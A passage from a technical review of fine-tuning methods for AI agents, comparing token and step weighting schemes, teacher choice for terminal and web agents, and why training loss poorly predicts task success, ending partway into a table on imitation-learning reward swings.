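The choice of tokens mattered more than the formula for the weights. Fixed weights did nearly as well as softmax weights with tokens chosen by the shuffling test, and both did worse than ordinary SFT with tokens chosen by regular expressions. Ye and colleagues attribute the poor results with regular expressions to connecting phrases, which this method leaves in the same group as the reasoning. That would explain a smaller gain, but not why the scores fell below those of SFT, which also gives connecting phrases and reasoning the same weight.

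Ye and colleagues adapted Rho-1, a pre-training method, to agents. They trained a reference model on 5% of the data, kept the tokens whose loss fell from high to low during that training, and masked the rest. The resulting agent beat ordinary SFT on both unfamiliar benchmarks, but its score on StableToolBench fell from 43.1 to 24.5. Token weights can therefore substantially lower performance on some benchmarks, and an average score can hide which ones.

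Ye and colleagues also recorded the training loss on each group of tokens. The reweighted model ended with a clearly lower loss on reasoning tokens than the SFT model and about the same loss on boilerplate. Boilerplate is so easy to learn that giving it less weight hardly changed the loss on it.

The two models therefore had different losses. The average over all tokens, without weights, would be lower for the reweighted model, though perhaps only slightly. For example, if reasoning tokens made up a fifth of the total and their loss fell from 0.50 to 0.40, while the loss on boilerplate stayed at 0.10, the average would fall only from 0.18 to 0.16. Because these are losses on training examples, some of the improvement could be memorisation, but the higher scores on unfamiliar benchmarks suggest that much of it was not. The published comparison gives one score per method and doesn't report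 variation across seeds, so the best evidence that the gain was not due to chance is the agreement between the two LLaMA models.

### Training only on chosen steps

Other researchers have weighted whole steps. In *ATLAS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o read expert trajectories and chose at most 30% of the steps in each, looking for those in which the agent made a plan, noticed key information, took a decisive action or corrected itself. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the full trajectories but masked the other steps, so the model read them without learning to imitate them. The training tasks came from ten environments, including a web shop, text games and simple tools, and four more environments were used only for testing.

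| Steps with a loss | Average score, training environments | Average score, new environments |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 60.52 | 36.18 |
| 30% chosen by GPT-4o | 65.91 | 38.36 |
| 30% chosen at random | 59.90 | 38.04 |
| 30% from the steps GPT-4o did not choose | 56.17 | 29.88 |
| 30% with the highest loss before training | 53.21 | 22.13 |

In the training environments, training on the steps GPT-4o chose scored six points higher than training on randomly chosen steps. In the new environments the difference was only 0.3 points, and training on a random 30% of the steps also beat training on all of them. The benefit there may come mostly from imitating the expert less, whichever steps are left out. But this can't be the whole explanation, because training on the steps GPT-4o passed over scored much lower.

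The last row matters for choosing weights from a loss curve. Chen and colleagues ranked steps by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and trained on those that the original model predicted worst, which was the least successful method in the table. They argue that a step can be hard to predict because it is important or because the expert has peculiar habits, and that training on high-loss steps teaches the model both the important steps and the habits. The softmax weights of Ye and colleagues also favour high losses, but only after a separate test has identified the tokens that depend on the request.

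Chen and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's choices with a measurement that doesn't use a language model as a judge. In two environments, they ran the agent five times from each step of an expert trajectory and averaged the rewards. They counted a step as critical if this average changed sharply there. Training on these steps gave almost the same scores as training on GPT-4o's, with 78.58 against 78.93 in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, and 60 for both in a weather-tool task. The measurement identified few steps because five runs give only a rough estimate, but these steps were evidently enough.

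Another of their experiments is less convincing. The original model succeeded more often when it took over from an expert just after a critical step than when it started from the beginning (76.4 against 54.8 in BabyAI, and 44 against 18 in a maze). Chen and colleagues conclude that the model can already manage the other steps by itself. However, the rest of a task is easier once an expert has played the first part, whether or not that part ends with a critical step, and they did not test starting after a random step.

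The main results in *ATLAS* are task scores, without a spread across seeds or each model's final loss on complete trajectories. The model trained on 30% of the steps could well have had a higher loss on the other 70% and still have completed more tasks, but confirming this would require measuring that loss.

*AREX* (2026), a report from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on an agent for long web research, does include unweighted losses by step. The AREX team first trained its model on complete successful trajectories. It then used fixed rules to find key steps of three kinds and computed the average loss per token in each:

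| Kind of step | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 0.232 |
| Finding evidence for the answer | 0.277 |
| Rejecting a wrong lead and changing direction | 0.298 |
| Summarising progress at a key point | 0.300 |

The key steps had losses 19% to 29% higher than ordinary ones, but an overall training curve would hardly show this difference. If one step in twenty were a key step with a loss of 0.300, and all steps were equally long, the average loss would be 0.235. Reducing the loss on key steps to that of ordinary ones would lower this average by only 0.003.

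The AREX team interprets the higher loss as a sign that the model had not learned these steps well enough. The loss could also be higher because key steps have higher entropy, since an agent can describe a change of plan in many ways. A training experiment is better evidence. After training on full trajectories, the team trained the model further on key steps alone, with everything before them masked. Replacing the key steps with the same number of tokens from random steps lowered accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 82.5% to 74.1%. Both versions also went through reinforcement learning.

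This 8.4-point drop was the largest from any change to the training recipe that the team tested. Replacing the recipe's step-based reinforcement learning with a standard method, for example, caused a drop of 3.1 points. The team published step losses only from before the extra training, so they do not show whether the two final models differed in average loss. The team also does not report the spread across seeds.

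### Weighting tokens by the model's own probability

The methods so far use a separate model or a set of rules to find the important tokens. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Generalization of SFT*, needs neither. It multiplies the loss on each token by the probability p that the model currently gives to it:

DFT loss = −sg(p) · ln p

The "stop-gradient" sg(p) tells the training program to treat the weight as a constant when it works out how to change the parameters. The slope of −ln p is −1/p times the slope of p. The weight cancels the factor 1/p, which leaves

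slope of the DFT loss = −(slope of p)

DFT therefore raises the probability of the example token, while ordinary SFT raises its logarithm. This apparently small change leads to a different ideal model. Suppose that in some context the next token is y with probability q(y). On average, DFT maximises

Σ q(y) · p(y)

which is the chance that a token drawn from the model matches one drawn from the data. The sum is linear in the model's probabilities, so it is highest when the model puts everything on the likeliest token.

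If two continuations have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts those same probabilities. The chance that a continuation sampled from the model matches the true one is then 0.52. A model that predicts 0.99 and 0.01 raises this chance to 0.598, but its expected cross-entropy is 1.85 instead of 0.67. A successful DFT run can therefore end with much higher cross-entropy than an SFT run. In a finite training set, most contexts occur only once, so DFT and SFT have the same ideal prediction for each example. They differ when the model has to make similar predictions in similar contexts.

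Wu and colleagues motivate DFT by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. They show that SFT is mathematically equivalent to rewarding the model for reproducing the example, with the reward divided by the model's probability of doing so. In their view, this division makes training unstable when the example is unlikely. But the slope of p also shrinks when p is small. The effect of SFT on the score from which the model computes a token's probability is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. The more certain difference is that DFT largely ignores tokens that the model considers unlikely, as the following values show:

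| Probability of the example token | SFT loss | SFT push on the token's score | DFT loss | DFT push on the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The DFT loss is small for tokens with very high or very low probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.001 adds less to the training loss than a token with a probability of 0.99. So a low DFT loss can mean either that the model has learned a token or that it gives the token almost no probability. Wu and colleagues found that DFT left more training tokens with very high probabilities than SFT did, and also more with very low ones. The low-probability tokens were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let".

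DFT worked well in mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. The other four models also did better with DFT than with SFT. Wu and colleagues tried four learning rates on one model, and DFT kept its lead. Within 10 to 20 steps, DFT had passed the best accuracy that SFT reached at any point. With better training solutions, its lead over SFT fell from 13.6 points to 9.0.

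Some of this gain may come from how the models generated their answers. Each model answered every question 16 times at temperature 1, drawing tokens with exactly the probabilities it had learned. A model with more concentrated predictions makes fewer random errors this way, even if its reasoning is no better. The 16 answers also come from a single trained model, so they don't measure variation between training seeds. Wu and colleagues did not test DFT on agents, and note that ordinary SFT may remain better for learning facts.

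### Soft targets and agent tasks

In *SoFT*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods and one of their own on agent tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,252 trajectories covering customer service, coding, web search and other tool use. Only about 14% of the tokens counted toward the loss, since the rest were instructions, tool descriptions and observations.

Their method, soft-target fine-tuning (SoFT), changes the target as well as the weight. Ordinary SFT aims for a probability of 1 on every example token. SoFT sets a lower minimum, such as 0.7. If the original model already gives the token at least this probability, the target is the original model's own prediction. If not, the target raises the token to the minimum and scales down all the alternatives in proportion. For a token with original probability p₀ and a minimum of m, this is the same as giving a weight

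a = (m − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

to the example, and the remaining weight, 1 − a, to staying close to the original model. With p₀ = 0.1 and m = 0.7, the example gets a weight of two thirds. DFT gives unlikely tokens the smallest weights, while SoFT gives them the largest but stops short of certainty. The minimum varies from trajectory to trajectory, so that each makes up a set share of the distance to ordinary SFT.

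Jing and colleagues tested the agents on eight benchmarks and counted a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a very low score on any one benchmark. They also measured the entropy of the models' predictions on the training data over the last tenth of training. For the four methods whose entropy they report, the results were:

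| Method | Combined score | Entropy of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 30.11 | not applicable |
| Ordinary SFT | 31.58 | 0.386 |
| DFT | 30.18 | 0.066 |
| Confidence weighting | 26.70 | 0.722 |
| SoFT | 36.93 | 0.395 |

DFT's low entropy is consistent with the derivation above. An entropy of 0.066 is equivalent to choosing among 1.07 equally likely tokens at each position, and 0.386 to choosing among 1.47. Despite this certainty, the DFT agent scored about the same as before fine-tuning. Confidence weighting, which is meant to keep a model from becoming too certain, had the highest entropy and the lowest score. But SFT and SoFT had almost equal entropies and scores more than five points apart, so measuring an agent's success still requires running it.

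Most of SoFT's lead comes from the customer-service benchmark τ². On familiar kinds of customer, the score was 48.3 without fine-tuning, 35.0 with SFT and 65.0 with SoFT. On new kinds, the scores were 20.7, 32.0 and 48.3 respectively. Without the two τ² results, the combined score would be 31.0 for SFT and 32.1 for SoFT. SFT did better on some tasks, such as work in a command-line terminal, where it scored 16.0 and SoFT scored 9.3.

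Rho-1 scored 32.93 here, slightly above SFT, although it had greatly reduced performance in the experiments of Ye and colleagues. In a parallel experiment by Jing and colleagues on mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning, it again fell far below SFT, scoring 48.3 against 59.5 with a 7-billion-parameter model. DFT was just as inconsistent, scoring 3.8 points above SFT with that model but 4.1 below it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DFT may have looked worse here than in the experiments of Wu and colleagues partly because a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, which gives less of an advantage to models that repeat the same answer. The training data and most of the models also differed.

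The training curves cannot be used to tell which method learned most, because each method averages a different quantity. Jing and colleagues note that the loss is small for DFT and large for confidence weighting simply because of their formulas. In the reasoning experiments, SoFT's loss hardly moved during training, yet SoFT had the highest combined score at both model sizes. Its targets lie close to the original model's predictions, so the loss starts near its minimum, and most of what remains is the entropy of the targets.

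Jing and colleagues applied one common measure to all the reasoning models. On held-out examples, they computed how much of the gap between the tokens' probability before fine-tuning and 1 each model had closed afterward. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Rho-1, confidence weighting and another weighting method, PriFT-mass, each closed about 36% of the gap, but their combined scores were 48.3, 60.2 and 64.6 respectively. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SoFT closed the least of the gap (7.2%) and had the highest score, while DFT closed the most (41.2%) and had the lowest.

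This is one of the clearest cases in which models with nearly equal fits to held-out examples differ widely in success. However, the measure of fit averages probabilities, not their logarithms. DFT maximises this same quantity, so its high value was to be expected, and a ranking by cross-entropy could differ. The measure also covers only the first 128 tokens of each response. Jing and colleagues trained each model with one seed and chose learning rates separately for each method, so small differences in their tables mean little.

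### Long and short episodes

The way a program averages the loss can also introduce weights that nobody chose. If it averages over all the steps in a batch, an attempt with twelve steps counts four times as much as one with three. If it first averages within each attempt, both count equally. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* that this choice can reverse an experiment's result. They used reinforcement learning instead of SFT, but both involve the same choice.

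Wang and colleagues trained two agents based on Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct to operate simulated phone apps by looking at screenshots. They trained one in the full apps and the other in apps without functions that the task did not need. For an alarm task, for instance, the pruned clock app had no stopwatch. They tested both agents in the full apps. The agent trained in the pruned apps succeeded in 56.1% of attempts and the other in 51.6%. Surprisingly, the gain came entirely from tasks whose apps had not been pruned.

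To explain this, Wang and colleagues took one partly trained agent and continued its training in four ways, combining full or pruned apps with either kind of averaging. They then tested 51 kinds of task that the agent had practised earlier but not during this last phase. With three seeds, this made 153 attempts, 81 of which the agent had solved before the last phase.

| Averaging | Solved after training in full apps | Solved after training in pruned apps |
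|---|---|---|
| Over all responses | 62 | 80 |
| Within each episode first | 80 | 70 |

The pruned apps looked better by 18 tasks when long episodes (attempts at a task) counted for more, but the full apps looked better by 10 when all episodes counted equally. The difference between the two gaps had the same sign for all three seeds. A researcher who had used only one kind of averaging would have reached a firm and possibly wrong conclusion about which apps to build.

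The reinforcement learning method gives each episode an advantage, which is positive if the episode did better than other attempts at the same task and negative if it did worse. It applies this number to every response in the episode, so an episode's total influence is its advantage times its length. In the full apps, more of this influence came from long successes, in which the agent went through unneeded functions before reaching the goal. Wang and colleagues conclude that training reinforced this wandering and that the habit spread to other tasks. After the last phase, this agent failed 24 tasks it could solve before, and 21 of those attempts ended in loops.

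Further runs support part of this account. Using equal weights only for episodes on the pruned tasks restored the agent trained in full apps from 62 to 79 successes. Using them only for successful episodes raised it to just 64, though this should also have restored it if the long successes were the whole problem. Using them only for failed episodes raised it to 66. Restoring the agent required equal weights for both successful and failed episodes, which the account does not fully explain.

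Reinforcement learning has no final loss comparable to that of SFT, and engineers usually track the share of successful training episodes instead. With averaging over all responses, the agent in the full app solved 142 of its 384 training episodes in the last phase, and the agent in the pruned app solved 141 of 384. The apps differed slightly, but these figures did not show that one agent was losing skills that the other kept.

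## Web and terminal agents trained on different teachers

Developers who train agents by imitation often keep ordinary SFT and change the data instead of the loss weights, for example by choosing a different teacher. In two recent studies, the teacher whose data gave the lower training loss produced the worse agent, even though every run averaged the same kind of penalty over the same kind of tokens.

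### Four teachers and one recipe

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn Stack Overflow questions into terminal tasks, each with files, a reference solution and automatic tests. Of the 36,846 tasks, they kept the 15,389 whose reference solution passed the tests. Four models then attempted these tasks through Terminus-2, a simple program that connects a model to a terminal. In each turn, the model writes an analysis, a plan and some commands, then receives the terminal's output.

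The researchers took about 8,100 tasks that all four teachers had solved and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on each teacher's solutions, with the same settings and number of training steps. They tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Turns per trajectory | Final loss, 32B student | Score, 8B student | Score, 32B student |
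|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 0.063 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 0.063 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 0.070 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 0.183 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The teacher that performed best as an agent produced the worst students, and the weakest teacher produced the best. Final training loss was no better at predicting the students' scores. Three of the 32B students ended with losses between 0.063 and 0.070, meaning they gave the teacher's next token a typical probability of 93% or 94%, but their scores spanned four points. The student of DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest score, although it gave its teacher's next token a typical probability of only 83%.

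Some of these gaps are small. The students of DeepSeek and GLM-5 differ by three successes out of 267 attempts, three on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports standard errors of up to 1.4 points, also from three runs per task, for 8B models that scored about 10% or less. At a score of 20%, the error could be as large as 2.4 points. The gap between the students of DeepSeek and Claude is probably real, because it is about 14 successes and has the same direction and nearly the same size for the 8B students. Yang and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between training seeds.

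### Looking before acting

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the teachers work. DeepSeek often lists a directory or reads a file before changing anything, and checks the result afterwards. Claude tends to run the right commands immediately. A student that imitates Claude's trajectories learns to act without inspecting the machine first, which works only if it can guess the machine's state as well as Claude can. A student that imitates DeepSeek learns a routine of inspecting and checking that it can use on unfamiliar tasks.

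To measure this, they divide the teacher's commands into observation commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, which display something, and action commands, which change files or run programs. Both kinds are the agent's own output, whereas in *Don't Mask the Environment* the word "observations" refers to the terminal's replies. The Targeted Observation Ratio (TOR) is

TOR = (action commands with a relevant earlier observation command) / (all action commands)

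An earlier observation is relevant if its path matches, contains or directly relates to the path of the action. Suppose an agent lists the directory `src`, reads `src/utils.py`, edits that file, creates another file in `src`, runs a script from elsewhere without reading it, and installs a package. Two of its four actions, the edit and the file creation, follow a relevant observation, so its TOR is 50%.

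The teachers' ratios were 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek, the same order as their 32B students' scores. Even DeepSeek's ratio is low, although its full set of trajectories contains almost as many observation commands as action commands (138,488 and 153,496). One reason is that DeepSeek often ran observation commands only after its actions, as it did in 48% of the turns that contained both kinds of command. In another 30%, the observations came only before the actions. An observation after an action raises TOR only if a later action concerns the same path, so TOR measures only part of the routine that Yang and colleagues consider valuable.

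Four teachers differ in many ways, and a matching order could easily be a coincidence. Yang and colleagues therefore ran several further tests.

Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek's trajectories teach students to recover from errors. To test this, the researchers trained students on only the 1,700 tasks where no teacher's trajectory contained an error message. The 32B students scored 10.5% with Claude as teacher, 11.2% with Qwen3.5-Plus, 15.4% with GLM-5 and 19.1% with DeepSeek. With about a fifth of the data, DeepSeek's student lost only 1.5 points, while the others lost four to six. Its lead over Claude's student grew to about 23 successes in 267 attempts. This result is better evidence of a teacher effect than the main comparison, and it makes error recovery an unlikely cause of DeepSeek's lead.

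Other tests used only DeepSeek's trajectories. The researchers collected five attempts at each of 1,100 hard tasks and trained students on different selections of the successful ones:

| Selection | TOR | Score, 8B student | Score, 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| High TOR | 14.3% | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| Random | 13.5% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Low TOR | 11.1% | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Shortest | 15.5% | 6.0% | 13.9% |
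| Longest | 14.8% | 5.2% | 12.7% |

The first three rows support the account, though the 32B students in the high and low rows differ by only seven or eight successes. The last two rows are evidence against the idea that longer trajectories are better, since the longest gave worse students than the shortest. They are also evidence against TOR as a general predictor of quality, since the longest trajectories had a higher ratio than the random selection but gave worse students at both sizes. Oddly, the shortest trajectories had a higher ratio than the ones chosen for a high ratio, so it may have been calculated or averaged differently in the two comparisons.

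The masking experiments deal more directly with what a student learns. In DeepSeek's 8,100 trajectories, the researchers masked every turn that contained only observation commands. In a second experiment they masked fewer turns and kept the number equal, so that only the kind of turn varied:

| Masked turns | Turns with a loss | Score, 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 20.6% |
| Some untargeted observation turns | 6.5 | 19.7% |
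| Random observation turns | 6.5 | 19.1% |
| Half of the targeted observation turns | 6.5 | 17.2% |
| All observation-only turns | 4.4 | 13.8% |

Masking all the observation-only turns lowered the 32B student's score by a third and the 8B student's by nearly two thirds, from 10.5% to 3.8%. It also removed 40% of the turns that carried a loss. Having less training text is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since Chen and colleagues trained on a random 30% of steps in *ATLAS* and performance on familiar tasks barely fell. Comparing masks of equal size controls for the amount of text properly, but the effect is much smaller. Masking targeted observations instead of random ones led to about five fewer successes in 267 attempts, which could be chance.

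In the most useful test, Yang and colleagues instructed Claude to inspect the environment thoroughly and verify the contents of files before changing them, then had it solve the same tasks again. Its TOR rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the 32B student's score rose by about four points to 19.5%, level with GLM-5's student. Claude also solved more of the full task collection, 95.4% instead of 88.7%. The instructions may have changed more than the number of observations, but they improved the training data without changing the teacher or the tasks.

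Training on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's score from 3.4% to 16.1%, about what it scored after training on 8,100 of Claude's successful ones. The 8B student gained much less, going from 2.5% to 3.5%.

### What a loss of 0.183 can mean

The four losses are measured on different texts, so they are not comparable. DeepSeek's analyses and plans may simply be harder to predict than Claude's. Qwen3.5-Plus's may be easier for the students to predict, because it belongs to the same family and probably writes more like them. Memorisation may also lower some losses more than others.

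Yang and colleagues instead attribute the high loss to the difference between DeepSeek's habit of observing and what Qwen3-32B would do by default, and they take the difficulty of imitating a teacher as evidence that the teacher has something to offer. Arithmetic makes the first claim doubtful. The student trained on DeepSeek had a loss about 0.11 higher than the others. If one token in fifty decided whether to look or to act, and these tokens caused the whole gap, each would need an extra loss of about 5.5. The student would then give DeepSeek's choice a probability below half a percent, even after training on thousands of examples of it. The extra loss more likely comes from ordinary wording spread over many tokens. The researchers could check this by calculating separate losses for the analyses, plans and commands, but they published only the overall average.

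They also point to the size of the gradient over the last tenth of training, which was smallest for the student trained on DeepSeek (0.30) and largest for the one trained on Claude (0.46). They take this as a sign that the DeepSeek student had settled into a stable imitation of its teacher. Another possible reason is that DeepSeek's trajectories have almost twice as many turns as Claude's. Averaging over more tokens usually makes the gradient less noisy and therefore smaller.

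The success rates do not depend on any of this. The same recipe, applied to successful solutions of the same tasks, produced agents of different quality. Someone choosing a data set from the training curves would have had no good reason to prefer any of the three with equal losses, and might well have rejected the fourth, which was the best. However, the equal losses do not show that those three students had learned equally well from their teachers, and the results do not show that loss is a poor guide when the data stay the same.

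The masking experiments could have answered that last question, but Yang and colleagues report only the scores. Both the masked and the unmasked student trained on DeepSeek's action commands, so their losses on new examples of those commands would be comparable. If these losses were close despite scores of 13.8% and 20.6%, the case against using loss to predict task success would be much stronger.

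A high loss is not a reliable sign of good data either. Chen and colleagues got their worst agent by training on the highest-loss steps from a single expert's trajectories. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, had a similar result with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the only teacher. They trained Qwen3-8B on the openings of long trajectories, then on only the continuations to which it already gave the highest probability. With eight attempts per task on the first version of Terminal-Bench, this agent succeeded 126 times, compared with 110 for one trained on everything. Using half of the continuations gave 122 successes. Loss may therefore relate to success in opposite ways when it is compared between teachers and within one teacher's work.

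The finding that strong agents can be poor teachers has more support than the proposed explanation. Raoof and colleagues also found that the model with the best benchmark results was not necessarily the best teacher of terminal and coding agents. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), which concerns answers to prompts instead of agent trajectories, the strongest teacher produced the weakest student on a test called CL-bench, although the students' scores ranged only from 19.7 to 22.8. But GPT-5, the obvious choice of teacher, did better in an experiment with visual agents in *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026). Average accuracy was 39.8 with GPT-5 as the teacher and 37.6 with an open-weight model, based on a single run over a tenth of the test questions.

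### Web agents and three versions of Gemini

Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, trained agents to use websites, including a forum, an online shop and a map. They generated 3,000 tasks on six such sites, had a teacher attempt them, and kept the attempts that another language model judged successful. They tested the students on 381 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses the same sites but has tasks written by people. In one experiment they trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on data from three of Google's Gemini models:

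| Teacher | Teacher's success on the training tasks, by site | Training examples | Student's success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% to 85% | 16,353 | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% to 68% | 14,859 | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% to 46% | 10,943 | 24.9% |

Lù and Reddy report that training on data from Flash gave a lower loss than training on data from Pro but produced a much worse agent. They do not publish the losses, so readers cannot judge how large the difference in loss was. The student of 3 Pro completed 43 more of the 381 tasks than the student of Flash. That gap is too large to be due to chance in testing, although some of it could come from variation between training runs.

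The losses are even harder to compare here than in the terminal experiment, because the teachers did not solve the same tasks. Flash solved far fewer, presumably the easier ones, and the steps in an easy task may be easier to predict. A student could then have a low loss because its training examples were simple, and do badly on WebArena for the same reason.

The amount of data explains little of the gap. When Lù and Reddy trained a newer student, Qwen3.5-9B, on 9,999 of Gemini 3 Pro's examples instead of all 16,353, its success rate fell only from 41.5% to 40.2%. The student of Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly as many examples as the student of Gemini 3 Pro but did nine points worse.

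A teacher's benchmark score was misleading in both studies. In Lù and Reddy's study, the better teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, scored slightly lower on WebArena than Gemini 3.1 Pro, 51.2% against 53.8%. It was better at the training tasks, but this does not necessarily contradict the results of Yang and colleagues, who removed differences in task success by using only tasks that every teacher had solved. Lù and Reddy left those differences in.

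In a further experiment, Lù and Reddy kept Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher but allowed it to reason for longer before each action. The Qwen3.5-9B student then succeeded on 24.4% of tasks, down from 41.5% with the shorter reasoning and below its 31.0% before any fine-tuning. The teacher also solved somewhat fewer tasks when it could reason for longer, but its decline was far too small to explain the student's. Lù and Reddy suspect that the teacher did more of its reasoning without showing it and wrote only a summary for the student to learn from.

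They also altered the written reasoning but left the actions unchanged. Removing the reasoning lowered the student's success rate from 41.5% to 33.6%. Cutting each passage off after 500 characters lowered it to 31.0%, and after 250 characters to 26.8%. Students that imitated identical actions therefore differed by nearly 15 points. Truncated reasoning was worse than none, perhaps because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through.

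### The same trajectories at different learning rates

In an earlier workshop paper, *Fine-Tuning Web Agents* (2024), Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on successful trajectories from two larger models and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They then measured how much probability each student gave to the larger models' trajectories. Every student was scored on the same text, so a higher probability did mean a better fit.

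The tasks came from WorkArena, a benchmark in which agents use business software for tasks such as filling in forms and ordering equipment. On new versions of familiar tasks, the learning rate that produced the worst predictions of the experts' trajectories produced the best agent. On entirely new tasks, all the learning rates led to similar predictions, but one student almost completely lost the ability to do the tasks. That student also failed on MiniWoB, a collection of very simple web tasks. Each result is the average of two training runs, and the probabilities come from a modified measure that may not rank models exactly as cross-entropy would.

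Caccia and colleagues tested one of the runs on new tasks at three checkpoints. It performed best after only 5,120 training examples. After 10,240, it completed only one task. The agent's instructions included an example of a correctly formatted answer, a click on an element called "a324". At the two later checkpoints, whenever the task was to change the current user, the agent began by clicking on "a324", whatever was on the page. It had also mostly stopped writing out its reasoning before acting.

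They suggest two causes. The agent may reach situations that never arise in the experts' trajectories, and fine-tuning may erase reasoning skills the model already had. The missing reasoning fits the second cause better, and so does a separate comparison of training sets. The agent trained only on trajectories with written reasoning did best, with a success rate nearly 15 points above the original model's and almost five points above that of the agent trained on the next best set.

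## Checkpoints with nearly equal loss and very different rollouts

In Caccia and colleagues' web-agent run, the good checkpoint and the nearly useless one were thousands of training examples apart. In some control tasks, a single training step can turn a good policy (a model that chooses each action from what it currently observes) into a poor one while the loss hardly changes.

### How small errors accumulate

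In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's actions in the situations, or states, that the expert reached, but its own mistakes can take it to unfamiliar states and lead to more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the expert's states, the task has T steps, and no step can cost more than 1. Then

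expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps it can spoil.

Some problems really are this bad. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite one in which the expected number of mistakes is

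T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε)

The formula fits, for instance, a model that has to write 0 and 1 alternately and looks only at the last digit. One slip puts every later digit out of step until a second slip corrects it. For ε = 0.001, the numbers are:

| Length T | Expected mistakes when each previous digit is correct | Expected mistakes when the model reads its own digits | Bound T²ε |
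|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

The error rate on correct histories is one in a thousand in every row, so a held-out loss would be the same for all three lengths.

In many tasks, the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps. Ross and colleagues proved that the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's then grows only in proportion to T, provided the policy has a low error rate in the states it reaches itself. Their method, DAgger, therefore runs the policy, records what the expert would have done in each state, and adds those actions to the training data.

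*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid the squared growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the policy's shortfall grows at most in proportion to trajectory length if the expert always acts the same way in a given state and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Cross-entropy adds up over a trajectory, so training on it limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert at any point. In the 2024 paper's tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the policy's relative shortfall did not grow with length.

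*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force at a joint. This can happen even when the training loss is easy to minimise.

### A smooth loss and a jagged reward

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, looked for this kind of amplification inside single training runs. They trained policies to control five simulated bodies, but did most of their experiments on Walker2d, a two-legged figure that has to walk without falling. An expert trained by reinforcement learning walked 1,000 times, for up to 1,000 steps each. The imitator trained on 900 of these walks, and the held-out loss measured the distance between its actions and the expert's on the other 100.

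The researchers deliberately made imitation easy by using a deterministic expert and simulation, plentiful data, and an imitator network large enough to represent the expert exactly. They tested each checkpoint from the same 20 starting positions.

The held-out loss fell smoothly, but the reward swung up and down. For one stretch of training, the researchers tested the model after every step. Reward varied by more than half of its maximum, even between neighbouring steps, while the loss varied by less than 1% of its range. They also shifted the parameters of two checkpoints slightly along two directions that training might have taken, which gave a grid of about 40,000 policies around each checkpoint. Policies that walked well were next to policies that walked badly, although the loss changed almost linearly across the grid.

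### Ruling out other causes

Block and colleagues tried 278 variations of the training set-up. The table shows some of them for a transformer imitator. A reward of 1 equals the expert's average, and the swing is the gap between the highest and lowest reward in the middle half of training. Each number is the median of three seeds.

| Change to training | Final held-out loss | Average reward, middle half | Swing in reward |
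|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.013 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
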